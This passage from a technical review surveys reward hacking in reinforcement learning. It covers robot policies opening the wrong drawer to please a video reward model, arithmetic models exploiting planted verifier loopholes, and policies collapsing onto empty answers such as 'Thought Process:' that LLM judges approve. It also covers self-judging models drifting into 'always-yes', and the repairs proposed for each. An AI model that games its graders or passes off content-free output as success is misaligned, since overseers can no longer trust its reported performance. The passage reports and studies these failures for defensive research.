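| Second | Near-red | No | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No | 18% | 0% |

In the first set-up, training on true success removed the wrong stacks, so the task was learnable. The third row is the most surprising. It includes the same near-red cubes in the same places as the first row, yet adding episodes with a decoy that Robometer could recognise removed the mistakes with the decoy it could not recognise.

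The second row also shows that the rule's prediction depends on which scores are compared. Wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all rollouts 0.34, so the version of the rule that worked for the drawers would have predicted more wrong stacks. They disappeared because correct stacks scored 0.73. To apply the rule, developers have to know which outcomes the policy can exchange for one another. The researchers learned this by swapping the cubes, but a similar test may be harder to arrange in a less tidy task.

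### Scoring the episode with the other objects put back

Opening the wrong drawer scores well because the upper drawer visibly moves. Luo and colleagues removed this source of reward by changing the images that Robometer scores. After each episode, the program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its initial position, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show an arm moving in front of a cabinet whose upper drawer hasn't moved.

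This lowered the mean score of the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes kept a mean of 0.61. Three training runs on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as with the completion signal. On the physical robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%. In the stacking set-up, wrong stacks fell from as high as 69% to zero in all three runs, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

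Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not help. In stacking, 47 to 91 of 128 episodes still ended with the wrong cube on the block. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre. It failed on the drawer task because the arm had also nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes. The rule therefore cancelled nearly all the reward for succeeding, and successes fell from 88 to 25 of 512 episodes.

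Re-rendering needs no labels of success or failure, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. The list supplies the distinction between these objects and others that Robometer fails to make. The method doesn't penalise the robot for disturbing other objects, because it hides their movement from the reward model. Across all episodes, including successful ones, the share in which the upper drawer opened by more than 20 mm still rose by 4.7 points, about as much as under the completion signal.

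When outcome labels are available, a small classifier can also provide the reward. The researchers trained one on 384 labelled drawer episodes. Using it as the reward raised success on the second cabinet layout by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score worked equally well.

### A check before training, and what it can miss

Luo and colleagues propose using the rule to test any reward model before training, since it only needs rollouts of the starting policy. Developers run the starting policy, label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all of them with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The test took between 120 and 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run,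 which is few enough for people to label the videos by hand when there is no simulator. In videos of the starting policy on the physical robot, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures a mean score of 0.59, successes 0.34 and all trials 0.10, so the test would have detected the problem there too.

The check predicted the direction of the change correctly in all nine sets of training runs the researchers tried it on, and they made seven of those predictions before training. However, all nine sets come from two simulated tasks, and the check doesn't reliably predict the size of the change. Among the sets it flagged, the increase ranged from about 4 to 48 points.

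The check also requires someone to name the failure in advance. If the researchers had grouped all the drawer policy's failures together, the group's mean score would have been about 0.25, below the overall mean of 0.32, and the check would have missed the problem. Picking up or moving the wrong object is an easy failure to think of, and current robots do it even without reinforcement learning. The benchmark *InstructMove* (2026) reports 18 failures by π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy. In 15 of them, the robot lifted an object that resembled the right one in a feature such as colour or shape. The exploits that Atari agents found under frozen reward models would have been much harder to name in advance.

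The failure must also occur in the sample. A behaviour that occurs in one in a thousand episodes has a 60% chance of not appearing in 512 test episodes. If the policy keeps producing it at that rate during training, it has a 99% chance of appearing in 5,040 episodes, and the algorithm can then reinforce it.

Experiments on coding tasks confirm that a low initial rate of exploiting a loophole offers limited reassurance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which language models could pass programming tests through a loophole instead of solving the problem. A model that used the loophole more often before training sometimes took longer to start using it in half its rollouts, and a model that rarely used it could discover and adopt it quickly. The time to reach that halfway point also varied widely for the same starting model, depending on the learning rate,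 the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem.

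## Arithmetic training with planted errors, and judges that approve empty answers

In the SimHack coding runs, how often a model used a loophole before training did not reliably predict how fast the loophole would spread. Arithmetic allows a cleaner test because the experimenter can choose the loophole. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can grade these without mistakes, so they planted known errors in the grades used for training and tracked true accuracy separately.

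Their main experiments trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. At each step, the model gave four answers to each of 64 new sums, and a variant of the group-relative rule updated the model based on the marks. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

A *random* error depends only on whether the answer is correct. If a verifier accepts every wrong answer with 20% probability, the policy can improve its chances only by answering correctly, and the error rate stays the same throughout training. A *systematic* error depends on some other property of the question or answer, such as its format or a particular word. The policy can learn to produce or avoid that property, so the error rate can change a lot during training.

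Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. Training is *delayed* if true accuracy lags behind training with a correct verifier but ends at a similar level. It reaches a *plateau* if accuracy rises and then stops well short of that level. It *collapses* if accuracy eventually falls, often to almost nothing. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums after training:

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
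|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
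| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

OLMo reached 80.0%, which is 13.5 points below its result with a correct verifier, so "delay" understates the effect. Apart from this case, random errors had little effect, and so did systematic false negatives. When the verifier rejected a format, the policy stopped using it and then learned from correct marks.

The researchers also tried an extreme version, a verifier that rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words until the language-detection software no longer classified the text as English. After a longer delay, both then got better at arithmetic. A policy can escape this way only if it can change whatever triggers the rejection. If a verifier rejects every answer to some kind of question, the policy learns nothing from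 those questions.

When the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one, almost every wrong answer fell within the tolerance by about step 50. All four answers to a sum then got the same mark, so every advantage was zero and learning stalled. The "Certainly" error worked similarly. The policy began its answer with the word, reasoned as before, and got full marks whether or not the result was right.

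The policy trained on "Certainly" could still do the sums, but less reliably. With 16 attempts per sum, Qwen got at least one correct answer for 90.0% of sums after this training, compared with 86.2% before any training and 91.0% after training with a correct verifier. After the "python" run, it did so for only 4.0%. That policy wrote a short program and then made up the output, because it couldn't run code. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05, when the correct answer is 79.637.

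The plateaus and the collapse recurred with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo.

### Which false positives spread

"Certainly" and "python" have different effects because of the behaviour that comes with each word. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$, which is an average over the outputs $y$ that contain it:

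$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ contains } t\big].$$

Here $A^*$ is the group-relative advantage computed from correct marks. In the earlier group of four, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the three wrong answers has −0.58. If the trigger occurs in the correct answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is 0.58. If it occurs only in two wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58. A positive value means outputs with the trigger are better than average.

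The researchers collected 9,216 answers from the untrained OLMo model and listed three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They then ran 51 training runs, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing one particular phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Accepted phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
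| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases appear in ordinary worked solutions, so the policy could use them constantly and still do the sum. Training stalled at a plateau. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt endlessly instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it disappeared harmlessly during training.

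It is more accurate to treat conditional advantage and initial frequency separately, as Egashira and colleagues do, than to multiply them. The sign of the conditional advantage indicates whether the trigger is compatible with solving the task. If it is not, the initial frequency helps determine whether the trigger takes over or dies out. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe the loss of accuracy as following the product of the two quantities, but that product does not order these four cases. From the top of the table, the products are 0.033, 0.011, −0.017 and −0.008, and the best and worst results both have negative products.

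An accepted phrase can die out because an update to a neural network also changes the probabilities of outputs other than the one rewarded. Correct answers mostly lack "let me verify", so making them more likely makes the phrase rarer. If training only reweighted the starting policy's outputs by their rewards, answers with the phrase and correct answers would keep their initial ratio, since both earn 1. "Reason step by" was about twice as common as "let me verify" at the start, and it presumably spread before correct answers could make it rare.

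This is why a low initial error rate offers little protection. OLMo initially got 16% of sums right, so a phrase that appeared in 12.8% of its outputs could have caused a false-positive rate of at most about 15% at the start. Accuracy still fell to 2%, whereas it ended at 87.4% when the errors were random and the false-positive rate was 50%.

Reducing the verifier's error rate can make the trained policy worse. In another experiment, the verifier accepted near answers only above the true value, or only below it. This halved the range of accepted errors, but the policies, especially OLMo, ended up less accurate than when the verifier accepted near answers on both sides. This is probably because one-sided errors teach the policy to overestimate or underestimate, while errors on both sides leave the correct answer in the middle.

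The effect of these errors also depends on the starting policy. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the most destructive error had no effect on it. But accepting near answers, which only stalled the base models, made this model collapse at every tolerance except the strictest, 0.01%. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them put little pressure on it to improve.

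A loophole also does less damage when it works only some of the time. When the verifier accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the error and training was almost normal. At that rate, a correct answer received on average twice the reward of an invented one, so training consistently favored correct answers once the policy could produce them.

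To fix this, the researchers replaced the faulty verifier with the correct one at regular intervals. With the correct verifier at one step in ten, training was delayed instead of plateauing, but the "python" collapse was only slowed. Preventing that collapse took the correct verifier at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier accepted all such answers, so the policy then learned only from the steps with the correct verifier.

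### The factor J

For random errors, one number summarises most of the effect. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns a mark of 1 with probability $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the average mark is $\rho^+ + Jp$. Subtracting this average gives the expected advantages before division by the standard deviation:

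$$\text{correct: } (1-\rho^-) - (\rho^+ + Jp) = J(1-p), \qquad \text{wrong: } \rho^+ - (\rho^+ + Jp) = -Jp.$$

With a perfect verifier they would be $1-p$ and $-p$. Random errors therefore multiply the signal by $J$, which leaves its direction unchanged as long as $J$ is positive. If both error rates are 20%, $J$ is 0.6. If both are 50%, $J$ is zero and the marks contain no information. If $J$ is negative, training favours wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues derived these three regimes and confirmed them in experiments on code generation.

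False positives and false negatives lower $J$ equally, but their effects differ once advantages are divided by the standard deviation. In a large group with an average mark of $m = \rho^+ + Jp$, the gap between the expected advantages of correct and wrong answers is $J/\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, the gap is 2.5 with a perfect verifier. A false-negative rate of 50% reduces it to 1.67, and a false-positive rate of 50% reduces it to 1.02, although $J$ is 0.5 in both cases. For a policy that is right 80% of the time, the gap is 1.02 with the false negatives and 1.67 with the false positives.

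False positives should therefore do more harm while a policy is weak, and false negatives more when it is strong. This may be why, at $J = 0.3$, Rad and colleagues' coding policies scored 14.6 when false positives dominated and 16.0 when false negatives did, compared with 20.8 without errors. It would also fit OLMo's poor result on the sums with 50% false negatives, where accuracy was high late in training. Qwen's results don't show the same difference.

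### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a policy learned despite many wrong marks. Every mark was reversed for 40% of the questions, so $J$ was 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of competition mathematics problems. It reached 75.85% when all marks were correct. When the marks were reversed for half the questions, $J$ was zero and the policy learned nothing.

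These figures depend on the set-up. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% reversed marks, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. It also matters whether an error affects all answers to a question or just one. In a coding experiment by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, reversing the marks of whole groups for up to 15% of questions kept the best result within 2 points of normal training. Reversing 10% of individual marks lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

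Groups in which every answer is wrong may explain the difference. If the verifier reverses all four marks in such a group, they all change from 0 to 1 and every advantage stays zero. If it reverses each mark independently with a probability of 10%, there is a 34% chance that some but not all of the wrong answers pass. Training then raises the probability of wrong answers that passed by chance.

Even purely random errors do harm when training uses a KL penalty. The errors scale the reward's effect by $J$ but leave the penalty unchanged. This is equivalent to raising the penalty's coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta/J$, which at $J = 0.2$ makes it five times as strong. Longer training cannot make up for this, because the best policy under the penalty is worse. In El Mansouri and colleagues' fixed-length runs with a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. These runs also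 lacked clipping, a common limit on how far one update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points, so the set-up caused part of the loss.

Other studies find harm because their errors are not random. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with mistakes the model had made, so the verifier rewarded wrong answers that the policy already tended to give. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. But some systematic errors remain harmless because the policy never learns to exploit them. In a coding experiment by C. Zhang, incomplete tests passed some wrong programs and inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the false positives did not become more frequent over 800 steps.

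*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) uses real judges instead of planted errors. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions that have no single correct answer. Each question came with a list of weighted criteria, and a language model decided which of them an answer met. Three expensive models from different companies scored the trained policies on held-out questions.

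Across the three fields, policies trained with the small open model Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored an average of one point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. They achieved 95% of the available improvement, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the expensive models. An even cheaper rule for choosing judges left an average gap of 2.7 points, but the gap was 6.2 points on medical questions. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the training results, so a developer with a new task might not find an equally good judge without running similar trials.

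Plesner and colleagues' results show that a cheap judge often suffices, but its measured agreement cannot guarantee that it will. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed equally well with the expensive models, each with an F1 score (which combines missed and mistaken approvals) of about 0.76. The policy trained with Gemma was among the best, but a policy that started as Qwen3 8B and trained with Qwen3 8B as its judge collapsed and finished below its starting score. The researchers measured agreement on a fixed set of answers and did not test for exploitable errors.

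### Collapse onto empty and generic answers

A language model used as a judge can have an error like the planted "python" one without anyone putting it there. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered such an error when a training run failed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judge received a question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and had to output yes if the answers matched and no otherwise.

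Within one pass over 30,000 questions, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. In 94.26% of cases its entire response was "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were similar openings with no solution. The judge approved about 90% of these responses.

The run had a KL penalty, but its coefficient was 0.01. With a coefficient that small, a one-point error in the reward can multiply an output's relative probability by $e^{100}$ at the optimum, so the penalty could not have prevented the collapse.

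An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The same judge is right 94.3% of the time on VerifyBench, a benchmark of real attempts at questions with reference answers, yet it accepts "Thought process:" as a correct response to 87.8% of the problems in a mathematics test set. Responses without any content are clearly unfamiliar outputs, because nobody collecting attempts at a problem would think to include them.

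Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. Some evidence supports this. When the researchers removed the question from the judge's prompt, its average approval of ten empty or generic responses fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on mathematics questions. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

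A second case, by Li, Wu and Liu, concerns timing. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, although the runs differed only in their random seed. Most of the collapsed runs settled on empty outputs, and the policy was locked in within about 170 steps. A developer who had tried only one seed could easily have seen a healthy run and trusted the judge.

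The group-relative rule helps explain both the speed and the element of chance. When one answer in a group of $G$ passes and all the others fail, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.7 for a group of four and 2.6 for a group of eight. On a hard question, an empty answer can easily be the only one the judge accepts, so a single lucky sample causes a large update. Each reward for an empty answer probably makes it more likely on every question, since it fits them all, whereas rewarding a correct solution helps mainly with similar problems. Once all the answers in a group are empty and accepted, their advantages are zero, so nothing pushes the policy back toward real answers.

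### Training judges to reject them

To fix the judge, Zhao and colleagues created the kind of examples its training data lacked. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judged responses, had another language model write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. A typical fragment is just an opening line about finding two sets and their intersection. They labelled all the fragments incorrect, added them to the original data, and trained new judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

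The 7-billion-parameter judge approved the ten empty or generic responses in 0.1% of cases on average, and in 2.9% at worst. None of the ten were among the training fragments, so the judge had learned to reject more than the specific fragments it was trained on. Its accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.5%, close to the 95.0% of a judge trained without the fragments.

However, the judge trained without fragments already approved only 1.1% on average and 11.5% at worst. Most of the improvement over general-purpose models therefore came from training on judged responses, and adding the fragments removed much of the remaining error. That remaining error matters because a policy needs only one response that reliably passes. Zhao and colleagues tested the new judges on fixed responses and did not train another policy with them, so it is unknown whether a policy would find other responses that the judges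 wrongly approve.

Li, Wu and Liu did repeat the policy training after a similar repair. They searched for short texts that made their judge approve wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten seeds, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search still found texts that the repaired judges accepted in 8.75% to 31% of cases. The policy did not find them in these runs, but a longer run or a different policy might.

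### When the policy judges itself

Both repairs assume that the judge stays fixed while the policy trains. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied a model that writes answers and also judges them. Their system first turns an instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For example, a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel" becomes three questions. The reward is the share of questions that the judge answers with yes. The true reward comes from IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check.

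Training with a separate language model as the judge raised the policy's IFEval score from 73.9% to as much as 85.0%. When the policy judged itself and training updated both roles together, the score fell to 55.1% by step 400, while the reward the model gave itself rose. The researchers call this *always-yes collapse*, because the judge drifts towards approving every item on every checklist.

They give two reasons. First, the judge has the same blind spots as the policy, so it tends to be overconfident about exactly the answers that the policy finds easiest to produce. Second, the model can increase its reward without improving its answers. If the same parameters $\theta$ determine both the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the reward $r_\theta$, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

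$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

The first part makes highly scored answers more likely, and the second raises the scores of the answers the policy already gives. The second part is zero when the judge is separate and frozen.

Another experiment by Dash and colleagues helps to separate the two reasons. They used the initial policy as a fixed judge, which has the same blind spots but cannot become more lenient. After 200 steps the score was 73.8%, almost unchanged. Shared blind spots alone therefore removed the benefit of training, but the large decline appeared only when the judge could change. The collapse when Qwen3 8B judged its own descendant suggests that blind spots can do more damage in other settings.

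To stabilise self-judging, the system samples several verdicts for each checklist item and keeps training the model as a judge. Some training examples have known labels. Others are the policy's recent answers, which the system labels only when the sampled verdicts are fairly clear. A penalty lowers the rate of yes verdicts on answers that failed part of their checklist. In runs of 100 steps, the score reached 74.8% with the labelled examples and a strong penalty, 75.6% with a weaker penalty, and 76.3% with the policy's recent answers added. Sampling eight verdicts per item instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

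That is a gain of three points, compared with about eleven from the best separate judge in a longer run. The stabilised runs also ended after 100 steps, while the unstabilised version declined over 400, so they don't show that the model would stay stable for that long.

Comparing answers may be safer than approving them one at a time. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *V1* that models often overrate plausible wrong answers when they score their own solutions individually, and that they choose better when they compare two at once. Comparing pairs improved the accuracy of the selected solution by up to 10% on code and mathematics problems. A judge that compares two answers also can't declare both the winner, so it can't approve everything, but it could still consistently prefer the wrong one.

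A model can also supply its own reward without acting as a judge. In one common method, the policy answers a question many times and the most frequent answer serves as the reference. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which only 37% of these references were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. An early policy's wrong answers are scattered, so few of them match a wrong majority and most correctly receive zero reward. As training makes the answers more alike, more wrong answers match a wrong majority and are rewarded. In one run that their survey describes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study, obtaining true answers for 20% of the questions prevented such a collapse, but only when the researchers targeted the questions instead of choosing them at random.

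## Correct answers that the reward rejects because their form or method is unusual

Unlike the judges that approved empty answers, the rule-based programs used in much mathematical training usually err by rejecting correct answers, sometimes over a missing degree sign.

### How often verifiers reject correct answers

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a rule-based checker rejects correct mathematics answers. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, and Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program, compared the final answers with the answer key. It rejected 226,000 responses that gave an answer in the required format. Two language models re-examined these, and the researchers counted a response as correct only if both models judged it correct. By this count, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were correct.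 A manual check of 200 of them found one mistake.

The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses. The paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses, which would be far too high. There were about a million responses, and if most of the others passed, the verifier rejected roughly one correct response in ten.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar rate with three rule-based verifiers, using GPT-4o's judgement as the standard. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the verifiers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average (their recall). Recall dropped to 78% on a harder collection of mathematics problems and below 60% on general science questions, where one popular verifier had a recall of 47%. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers are long or complicated.

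Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote answers in ways that provably keep their meaning, which removed the need for a second judge. Four verifier configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two configurations of one software library disagreed on 49.9% of them, so a developer can greatly change the error rate by changing only the library's configuration.

### Notation, difficulty and method

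All three audits are about notation. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the answer key gives the interval $(-\infty,-5)$ and the response gives the inequality $k<-5$. In another, the key has "Any odd number of participants" and the response has "odd". Ordinary words in the answer or the key were the most common cause of wrongful rejection, followed by formatting and mathematical notation. These verifiers check only the final answer, so a solution by an entirely new method passes if its answer has the expected form.

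A verifier that reads the whole solution could reject a correct answer because of its method. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that judge solutions without a reference answer, and defined a problem's difficulty by how often 15 models solved it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study's verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The verifiers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the response. On hard problems their own answer was frequently wrong, and 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on those problems contained such a mistake.

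These figures measure how hard the problems are, not how unusual the responses are. A hard problem may call for an unusual method, but a verifier that gets the problem wrong will reject the standard solution too. Some of the rejections may also have been justified. Zhou and colleagues counted a response as correct if its final answer was right, and many of their problems were multiple choice, so a response could reach the right answer through luck or bad reasoning. That is more likely when few models can solve the problem properly.

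Learned reward models can also be strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. These results do not show whether the rejected correct responses were unusual.

### One rejected answer among eight

Suppose a policy samples eight answers to a question. Three are correct and use the conventional method, one is correct and uses a new method, and four are wrong. The verifier accepts only the conventional ones. The scores have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, which gives these group-relative advantages:

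| Answers | Score | Advantage | Advantage with a correct verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct, conventional | 1 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| One correct, new method | 0 | −0.77 | 1.00 |
| Four wrong | 0 | −0.77 | −1.00 |

When the reward rejects a correct answer because its method is new, training treats that method the same as a wrong answer. The rejection also makes correct answers look rarer than they are, which strengthens the push towards the conventional method.

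*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, a theoretical paper by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), describes what happens over many updates. In a simplified model where training only reweights existing solutions, the probabilities of two solutions $i$ and $j$ change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \phi_i - \phi_j,$$

where $\phi$ is each solution's score, here its advantage. If the verifier accepts both correct methods, the difference is zero and they keep their initial ratio of three to one. If it rejects the new method, the difference is 2.07 at the start and never falls below 2, so the new method shrinks exponentially relative to the conventional one. It keeps its one-to-four ratio to the wrong answers and disappears along with them:

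| Conventional, correct | New method | Wrong | Share of correct answers rejected | Chance that a group of eight includes the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 25% | 66% |
| 90% | 2% | 8% | 2.2% | 15% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

By the last row, an audit of the policy's own answers would find almost no false negatives, even though the verifier has not changed. The training reward and the true accuracy both look excellent. Developers run out of examples to correct, as Casper and colleagues point out about underestimated features. Sampling more randomly later may not help, since, as Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar note, it cannot recover strategies whose probability has vanished.

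A policy can often lose a rejected notation without harm. Egashira and colleagues' policies dropped the formats that the verifier rejected and kept learning arithmetic. Losing a method matters more, because the conventional method may be unable to solve the next problem.

Even a correct verifier does nothing to preserve a rare method. Chance differences between samples can shift the ratio between correct methods and eventually eliminate one of them.

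### A second check on rejected answers

Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, to catch correct answers that are rejected because of their notation. It checks only the answers that Prime Verifier has rejected, to determine whether they match the key. Its training examples included real rejected answers and artificial variants, half of them correct and half incorrect.

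The need for verifiers that recognize unusual correct answers is greatest early in training. When Qwen2.5-7B began training on difficult questions, with eight answers to each, Prime Verifier found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, while the two language models that served as annotators found none for 35%. For the 15% that made up the difference, the policy had produced a correct answer but got no training signal from it. The gap narrowed later in training.

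Suppose the policy samples answers in groups of eight, and the verifier independently rejects each correct answer with 20% probability. If the policy is right 10% of the time, these rejections raise the share of groups with no accepted answer from 43% to 51%. If it is right 80% of the time, almost every group still has an accepted answer. In practice, rejections cluster by question, because an awkwardly written answer key can make the verifier reject every correct answer to a question, however good the policy becomes.

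With TinyV the policies learned faster and ended up somewhat better:

| Policy and verifier | Average of four benchmarks | Questions with hard-to-check answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 51.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 54.5% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 57.2% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 60.0% | 69.1% |

Training took 6% longer. Most of the average gain came from the questions with hard-to-check answers, and each policy did slightly worse on one of the other three benchmarks. The researchers had also chosen training questions on which Prime Verifier was known to fail, so the gain on an ordinary collection would probably be smaller. Still, avoiding such questions hurts performance. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 53.0% on the hard-to-check benchmark after training on questions with simple answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026)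 likewise found that using a strong language model as the verifier mattered most when answers were difficult to check.

Another repair estimates the rate of false negatives, or correct answers that the verifier rejects, and adjusts the policy update to compensate. Gupta and Joshi describe a version by Cai and colleagues that estimates this rate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small verifier. This version raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false negatives depended on format, but the gain with real verifiers was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction assumes that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected, so it cannot identify a new method that the verifier always rejects.

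### Rewards for rare correct strategies

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to preserve rare strategies by rewarding them more. A language model groups a policy's eight solutions to a problem by their overall strategy. Two solutions of $x^2-5x+6=0$ by the quadratic formula go in the same group even if one shows more steps, while a solution by factoring goes in a different group. The method then divides each solution's advantage by $f^\alpha$, where $f$ is the size of its group and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how strong the effect is.

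The main measure is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, averaged over values of $k$ from 1 to 64. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the rarity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mathematics) | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| Olympiad physics | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
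| Medical cases | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |

Ordinary training made the policy worse on AIME by this measure, as one would expect if that training narrowed the range of solutions. Hu and colleagues also listed the methods people use to solve 20 AIME problems and checked which ones appeared among 32 attempts. The policy trained with the weight used more of these methods than the untrained policy on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem it used all five, up from two before training. The comparison does not include a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it does not isolate the effect of the weight.

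The weight cannot correct a false negative, and the formula implies that it can make one worse. Suppose the four wrong answers in the example use the conventional method but contain slips. The conventional group has seven members, so at $\alpha = 1$ each wrong answer gets $-0.77/7 = -0.11$. The rejected answer that uses the new method is alone in its group and keeps the full −0.77, seven times the penalty for an ordinary mistake. If the verifier accepts that answer, it gets 1.00, compared with 0.14 for a conventional correct answer. Training with this weight therefore depends more on an accurate verifier than ordinary training does.

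Other rewards multiply quality by diversity. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduced DARLING, which sorts $G$ responses into groups with equivalent content and gives each response the reward

$$r_i = Q_i \cdot \frac{G - n_i}{G-1},$$

where $Q_i$ is its quality score and $n_i$ the size of its group. After training on 10,000 chat prompts, DARLING had the best results for both quality and diversity among the methods compared. Multiplication means that a strange but bad response earns little. For the same reason, a good response with a quality score of zero gets zero, however original it is.

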